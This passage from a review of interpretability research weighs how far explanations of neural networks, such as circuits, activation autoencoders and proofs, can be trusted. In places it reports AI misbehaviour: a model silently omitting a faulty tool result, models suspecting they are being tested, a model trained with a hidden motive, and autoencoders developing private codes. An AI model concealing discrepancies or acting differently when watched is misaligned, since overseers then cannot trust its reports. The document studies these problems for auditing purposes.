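*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studied how much freedom the algorithm-first strategy gives the researcher. An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is the claim that intervening on those numbers affects the network in the same way that intervening on the variables affects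 the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which here amount to rotating or reflecting the activations, but the definition does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
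- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations determine the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can set the activations so that the rest of the network produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The researcher then finds the algorithm in the network because the map has computed it.

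The fifth assumption turned out to be unnecessary in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. Their algorithm for the task checks which of the sentence's two names is repeated and outputs the other. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that an untrained network was running the algorithm.

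Comparing the score with scores from scrambled networks, as in the dead-salmon test, would reveal this problem. But the comparison would not show which of several algorithms a trained network uses, because the theorem applies to all of them.

Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own as it trained. Even the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. A perfect map exists by the theorem, but it may not be possible to learn one that works on new inputs. An auditor can therefore make the test much harder to pass by limiting the map and testing it on new names.

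Researchers have not settled how strict the limit should be. There is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, so a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

### Several circuits in a language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few edges in common can all be faithful to the same behaviour in a language model. The argument relies on the number of possible circuits. A graph with 40 edges has about a trillion subsets of edges, each a possible circuit. If each subset produces a score between 0 and 100, and differences below 0.001 don't matter, then on average 11 million subsets share each distinguishable score. A model's top answer also usually leads by some margin, so even circuits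 with slightly different scores give the same answer.

The proof shows that such circuits exist but doesn't show that researchers will run into them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model more likely to give the intermediate answer than the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

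A researcher might report those 12 neurons as the cause of the change. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more sure after seeing results from one of the models, and therefore calls this pattern exploratory.

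Different circuits may still be parts of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to copy the next word. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed condition. They ran the same circuit-finding method three times for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

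The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38% of the edges found in either one, and two circuits from different bands shared 37%. A researcher with only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model copies the two kinds of word by different mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of that. Edges found in the circuits for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

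This conclusion depends partly on failing to find a difference, so the test's power matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, on a circuit's own band. They also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference. But they did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or inside individual components.

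The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their results support the claim that the model has one redundant copying mechanism, but not that any of the 75 lists of edges is *the* circuit.

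### The same model under 15,840 settings

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts examining the same model with the same tool would file the same account. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification.

Mahale fixed and timestamped the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The experiment varied seven choices, including the circuit-finding method, the type of ablation, the faithfulness metric and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven circuit-finding methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits.

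A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ settings lead to claim $c$, the share of pairs that lead to different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of settings, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers performs the task. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers performs it.

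Fixing one choice for both analysts did not solve the problem. The faithfulness metric mattered most, but even analysts who used the same metric would disagree 59.4% of the time. Circuit size, which follows from the other choices, made a much larger difference:

| Pairs of settings | Share giving different claims |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same faithfulness metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
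| Same circuit size, claim about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The last row is evidence in favour of circuit discovery. At a fixed size, the circuits that the methods found led to different claims less often than random circuits did, so the methods were detecting something about the model. When size was not held fixed, the circuits they found led to different claims more often than random circuits did, 73.2% against 67.7%. Mahale attributes this to large random circuits, which touch every component and so always lead to the same claim.

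The 27.5% figure is an average across circuit sizes with very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, while at every smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The advantage over random circuits comes entirely from circuits with 200 edges or fewer. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more often.

Mahale also tested whether these circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Pairs of circuits agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 60% of prompts. But circuits that are each right fairly often will agree on many prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable.

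Differences between the two studies could help explain the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from one method, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits answered only about half the prompts correctly. The criterion in more than half the surviving settings was comprehensiveness, which doesn't require a circuit to do the task alone. Some of the disagreement is therefore between circuits that a stricter test would have rejected. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so poor circuits don't explain all the disagreement.

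Mahale's study covers one model and one task. Mahale published a plan to repeat it on a Pythia model but had not run that experiment when the paper appeared.

### Explanations at different levels

Two explanations that seem to conflict may both be true. For example, one person can say that a calculator adds two numbers, and another can describe the voltages in its circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an interpretation of a circuit as faithful if its outputs stay within a set error of the circuit's outputs. One circuit can then have several faithful interpretations at different levels of detail, the most detailed being the circuit itself.

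This reply resolves some conflicts, but the main experiments were designed to rule it out. Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations at the same level, and Mahale turned every circuit into the same kind of claim. Although early and late layers can both contribute to a behaviour, they can't both contribute the most.

Researchers could instead describe circuits more coarsely, in the hope that the descriptions will agree. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites evidence that the coarser structure of circuits stays consistent during training and across models of different sizes. But in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the coarser description was more stable partly because it contained less information about the task. Circuits made of whole components were consistent from one input to another, but they were also largely the same for unrelated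 tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to each task but varied between inputs.

### Reporting all the surviving explanations

When the evidence does not single out one explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all those that fit it. For the network with two copies of its input, a researcher who has tested only ordinary inputs should report that either pathway is sufficient and that the data fit both explanations.

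Such a report can still support firm conclusions about what all the remaining explanations have in common. The postcode and broker rules both imply that the 40% rule has an exception, and that the exception covers the same past applicants. A lender who only needs to find and review those refusals doesn't have to know which rule is right.

Nobody can list every explanation of a large network that would pass the test. Even in networks with ten hidden neurons, Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of thousands. Researchers can instead run the search many times and report what recurs. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Mahale proposes reporting the share of defensible settings that lead to the most common claim, and accepting the claim only if that share reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The share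 for the early-layer claim was 41.1%, far below the lowest threshold of 80%.

However, agreement between settings does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because if every method in the search has the same blind spot, they can all support the same false claim. The share of settings that agree also depends on which ones the researcher includes, so someone who wants a high figure can leave out those that disagree.

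### Choosing by simplicity or usefulness

Choosing the smallest circuit, as scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues still found several explanations for their networks after taking sparsity into account. They also question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

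In the network with two copies of its input, choosing the smallest circuit gives the wrong result. It leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which no rule that treats the two parts alike can break. It also discards the only circuit that correctly predicts the effects of the interventions, the one with both parts. It is reasonable to test simpler explanations first, but a network that training has filled with redundant pathways may not have a simple explanation.

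Another reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that if an explanation only has to predict or control a model's behaviour, it may not matter that other explanations would work equally well.

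Whether this is enough depends on whether the difference between the rules matters for the intended use. The lender can use either the postcode rule or the broker rule to forecast how many of next month's usual applicants the model will refuse. But a refused applicant may ask whether applying directly would help. The broker rule implies that it would, while the postcode rule implies that it wouldn't, so the lender can't answer from past decisions and has to run the model again with only that detail of the application changed.

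## Tests by prediction and intervention

The consultant could have fitted the postcode rule or the broker rule to the lender's past decisions, but not to the model's answer for an applicant invented later. Correctly predicting a new result is therefore stronger evidence for a rule than matching old results equally closely, provided the rival rule predicts a different result.

Researchers train some explanations to do well on a test, and readers then take a good result on the same test as a sign that the explanations are accurate.

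### Explanations trained to pass their own test

An activation is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one position in a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for putting activations into English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

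The score is the share of variance recovered:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar h$ is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its public announcement of the method, Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

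Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's content. They kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became nonsense while the score rose.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even readable text can score well for the wrong reason. Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to identify the activation, and the score doesn't test whether the second is true. If the second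 part were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

One objection is that such clauses can greatly affect the reconstruction. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation moved the rebuilt activation enough to alter the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the score depends on where a clause moves the activation, not on whether the clause is true. How much this matters in practice depends on how often false claims score as well as true ones, which researchers can measure.

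Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, so they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim. They studied only claims about the input text. There are no known correct answers for claims about the model's reasoning, which auditors most want to check.

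In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test covered 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The explanations reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it mostly reflects the gist of the text.

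Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor relied on. For example, a verbalizer could write "lamp" whenever the story contains a key. The score stays high as long as the reconstructor has learned the same convention, but the code misleads a human reader. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

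Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. This check should detect a code that depends on exact wording or order. It could miss a code made of false facts, because a French translation would keep those facts.

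Explanations can become more useful and less accurate at the same time. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained autoencoders for three open models and tested them with another language model that had no part in the training. This reader saw only the explanation and answered questions about the original text. To check that the explanations conveyed more than the topic, they also gave the reader the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Before the reconstruction training, the reader assigned the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one. After a few hundred training steps, it assigned about 3 to 11 times as much.

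Unsupported claims and badly written passages also became more common as reconstruction improved. In the final explanations, 78–84% of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of these claims may still be true of the model's processing, since the judge compared them only with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, so the increase may not be universal. But neither study found the decrease we would expect if training for reconstruction rewarded truth.

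True information can also fail to improve the score. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal", when correct, rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation.

The developers don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations and checking any conclusion by other means. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a faulty code tool that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this. In another case, the model answered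 an English prompt in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

That discovery is much better evidence than the reconstruction score, because the autoencoder's training could not have created the faulty data. But a successful prediction supports a tool only if people couldn't easily have made it without the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examines four of the published cases, including these two, and reports that another Claude model could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone.

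### Raising a score without changing the explanation

Researchers can also inflate a faithfulness score by changing the model, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did with sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Both measures depend on how the model handles incomplete text. A review with words missing looks different from a complete one, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and added it to a classifier of film reviews. If the detector classifies the input as an ordinary review, the original model handles it. Otherwise, the combined system assigns the original answer zero confidence if the highlighted words are missing and full confidence if only those words remain.

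Suppose the original model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the wrapper it becomes 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest value possible for that review, although the model's prediction and the highlighted words are unchanged.

| How the highlighted words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
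|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored better than any of the real methods did without it. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews was unchanged.

A defender of comprehensiveness could correctly reply that the wrapped classifier is a different model and that deleting the highlighted words changes its output. But the two models differ only on reviews with words deleted, which users don't submit. Few developers would add such a wrapper on purpose, but a team that repeatedly picks the model with the best score could select for a milder version of the same behaviour without noticing.

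The wrapper would not help in a test where people use the explanation to predict the model's verdicts on new, complete reviews. It doesn't change those verdicts, so random words would still be useless for predicting them.

### Replacing Texas with California

An intervention inside a model can test a prediction about its mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Replacing Texas with California inside the model changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

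Researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses about 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features influenced one another and drew a graph of the computation. Features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas, which combined with features related to capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers grouped and labelled the features before running any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

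The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.

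If the model had used only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state should not have produced Sacramento, the capital of California. The result is good evidence that the original model represents the state and that this representation can determine the answer. Unlike a reconstruction score, this test depends on the role the explanation assigns to the state. Someone who thought the same features only registered the length of the sentence would have had no reason to expect Sacramento.

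But the experiment doesn't show how much the ordinary answer depends on this route. Lindsey and colleagues think the two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is a stronger change than removing them, and a strong enough change could override the shortcut even if the model normally relies heavily on it.

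A single swap also doesn't establish what the features represent. The California features might promote the word "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. A researcher could test this by making the same swap in a question about the *largest city* in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used interventions to check their autoencoder. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line normally ended in "rabbit", and the explanation of its state at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the explanation, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the second line then ended with "mouse" or a word that fitted the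 new rhyme. But the edited explanation contained "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made that word more likely.

Their next experiment avoided this. The system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. They edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, and made the same kind of change to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so promoting a word can't easily explain the result. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

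Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows only that the state affects the choice of number. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain answers, and each would respond to the change in the same way. Šekrst and Geld still recommend this kind of experiment as a routine check. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can apply that change to the model and see whether the behaviour fits the edited description.

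The same disagreement applies to evidence that models know when researchers are testing them. Explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measured rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model toward or away from such suspicion. On eleven evaluations, the rate was never higher with more realistic prompts than with the original ones. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But the results would look the same if that state represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of exam questions. Conversations in which real users paste in exam questions might help distinguish these possibilities.

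Interventions also take a lot of work, and published examples are usually the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The Texas result is good evidence about that one sentence, but it doesn't show how often the method would correctly explain others.

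### Predicting answers to related questions

Behavioural prediction tests are easier to run on thousands of cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model explained its answers to yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. For each of 7,000 questions, the researchers picked a related one from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

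Five other language models acted as observers. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted how the model would answer the related question. They did this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

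The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%.

Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. Prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers drew the related questions from real records, which avoids the odd inputs that Hsia and colleagues exploited.

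The test assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. But an unfaithful explanation can also help. For example, the addition method taught in school predicts Claude's sums without describing how Claude adds. To see how much this possibility might explain their results, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

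| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the models' privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations by outsiders with no access to the model produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Those explanations could still be accurate, because models with similar training may reason in similar ways. Even so, the gain alone can't show that an explanation came from knowledge of the model's own process. The small difference between the two columns is more relevant to that claim.

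An average gain can also hide explanations that mislead observers. Suppose observers correctly predict 80 of a model's 100 loan decisions without explanations. The explanations correct 10 of their mistakes but lead them to get 4 other decisions wrong. Their score rises to 86, and the average gain of 6 points doesn't show that 4 predictions got worse.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* counts how often an explanation is highly misleading, meaning that it leaves all five observers with the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle wrongly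 predicts that it would continue again, while a preference for sparing the women would predict both choices.

The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations did not help or made predictions worse. Some errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question would have had a gain of 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. The explanations produced gains of about 35% for these two models, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

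### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which observers had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They started with unexpected behaviours in realistic conversations. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, giving the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error, and changed them to "a" and "b". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 after the change.

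Thousands of such investigations produced a set of proposed changes with known effects. A change counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by no more than 15. The ineffective changes were also plausible, because an investigator had chosen to test them. An observer read the conversation and estimated the probability that a given change would be effective. In some runs, it could also use a natural language autoencoder or one of two other tools for reading activations.

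None of the tools improved the observer's predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held with observers from three companies. The result is notable partly because three of the four researchers had also worked on the original paper about natural language autoencoders. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the effective changes. That fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that the descriptions identify a state without explaining what it does.

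The same kind of tool did better in a different test. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive, and AI auditors identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder, compared with less than 3% without it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the conversation. The tools may therefore help auditors notice that something is strange, even if they don't help them predict what would change it.

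The result can also depend on the observer. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, so a test using only weak observers would have shown a benefit.

### A protocol for prediction tests

A researcher or auditor can combine the useful features of these experiments in six steps:

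1. **Fix the explanation and its rivals.** Write down each explanation in full before choosing the test cases, including the simplest rival that fits the existing evidence.
2. **Write down the predictions.** For each case, record what each explanation predicts, how to score it and how much error is acceptable. If an explanation makes no prediction, record that as well, so that nobody can supply one afterwards.
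3. **Use fresh cases.** Include ordinary inputs that played no part in developing the explanations, and others on which the explanations disagree.
4. **Include a baseline.** Ask observers to predict the same results without any explanation, and with an explanation written for a similar case or by an outsider.
5. **Run the model several times on each case.** Many models give varying answers, so compare how often a behaviour occurs instead of relying on a single response.
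6. **Report the size of the errors.** Give the error rate for each kind of case with its margin of error, and count the predictions that the explanation made worse as well as those it improved.

Ordinary data often lacks the cases on which the explanations disagree. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for these people could represent "doctor" or "male". Testing it on sentences about female doctors or male teachers would show which, but testing it on more texts like the training data would not, because both explanations predict the same activity there.

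If the claim is about mechanism, the cases should include interventions. For the Dallas sentence, a researcher could list ten other states, write down the answer expected after each swap, and report how many predictions were right and how strong an intervention each swap needed. Ten cases chosen in advance would be a much better measure of the explanation's reliability than one striking success.

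For the loan model, suppose the auditor tests the 40% rule, the postcode rule and the broker rule on three groups of new cases. The model in fact refuses low-debt residents of the postcode whether or not they use the broker. The auditor would then expect these error rates:

| New cases | 40% rule | Postcode rule | Broker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary applicants | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 invented low-debt residents of the postcode who apply directly | 100% | 0% | 100% |
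| 100 invented low-debt residents of other postcodes who use the broker | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The auditor should report the three groups separately. If all 1,200 cases were pooled, the broker rule would be wrong 16.7% of the time and the 40% rule 8.5%, even though the broker rule is better for ordinary applicants. The pooled figures depend mostly on how many unusual applicants the auditor chose to create.

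With no errors in 100 cases, the auditor can also rule out, at the 5% level, an error rate of 3% or more for the postcode rule among invented applicants of each kind. But the model might instead refuse low-debt applicants from any area where the lender has made few loans, and this postcode may be the only such area so far. That rule would make the same predictions as the postcode rule in all three groups. To distinguish the two rules, the auditor would have to write down what each predicts for an area the lender has not yet served, then run the model again on applicants from there.

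## Proving that an explanation holds

The auditor can run the lender's model on some applicants from a new area to see what it does with them. With the model's weights, the auditor may also be able to work out what it does with all of them at once. Statisticians devised hypothesis tests for things such as crops and patients, whose workings nobody can write down in full. A trained network, however, is a program whose output for any input follows from its weights by arithmetic, so a claim about every possible input is a mathematical statement that someone may be able to prove.

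### Sampling, checking everything and proving

Suppose the lender's model adds up points for each applicant and refuses anyone with 100 or more. The auditor wants to know whether the model approves everyone whose debt gives them 90 points.

A random sample can miss a rare exception, however large the sample is. Checking every possible applicant would find any exception, but if ten other characteristics can each take 100 values, there are $10^{20}$ combinations to check. A proof covers them all with one calculation. If the auditor can show from the weights that the other characteristics together never add more than 6 points, nobody in the group can reach 100.

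If one postcode adds another 20 points, the proof fails, even if almost nobody lives there. The auditor can also see from the calculation which characteristic caused the failure.

A proof can also fail when the claim is true. Suppose being under 21 adds 6 points, having had a mortgage for 20 years also adds 6, and nothing else adds any. An auditor who takes the worst case for each characteristic separately gets a total of 102 and cannot rule out a refusal. But nobody has both characteristics, so the true maximum is 96. To complete the proof, the auditor needs to understand how the characteristics are related.

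### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use this link between understanding and proof to evaluate explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check exhaustively, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

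The explanation is that a model's single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter. Copying is less reliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 1 input in 7,000 has no larger number.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs in three steps:

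1. They wrote a procedure that calculates a number from a model's weights.
2. They proved that, for any model with this architecture, the number is never higher than the model's true accuracy.
3. They ran the procedure on each trained model. The general argument and the record of the run together prove that the model is at least that accurate.

A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the argument in the second step holds for every model of this kind. Where the explanation leaves something out, the procedure gives the unexplained parts whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

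The explanation reduces the number of cases to check. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that a model must get the input 12, 30, 50, 20 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other distinct number, as in 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. Because order hardly matters, the procedure can also assume the worst order instead of trying each one. The work then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fifth power.

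Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the attention a number receives rises steadily with its size and depends very little on the last number. A procedure can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
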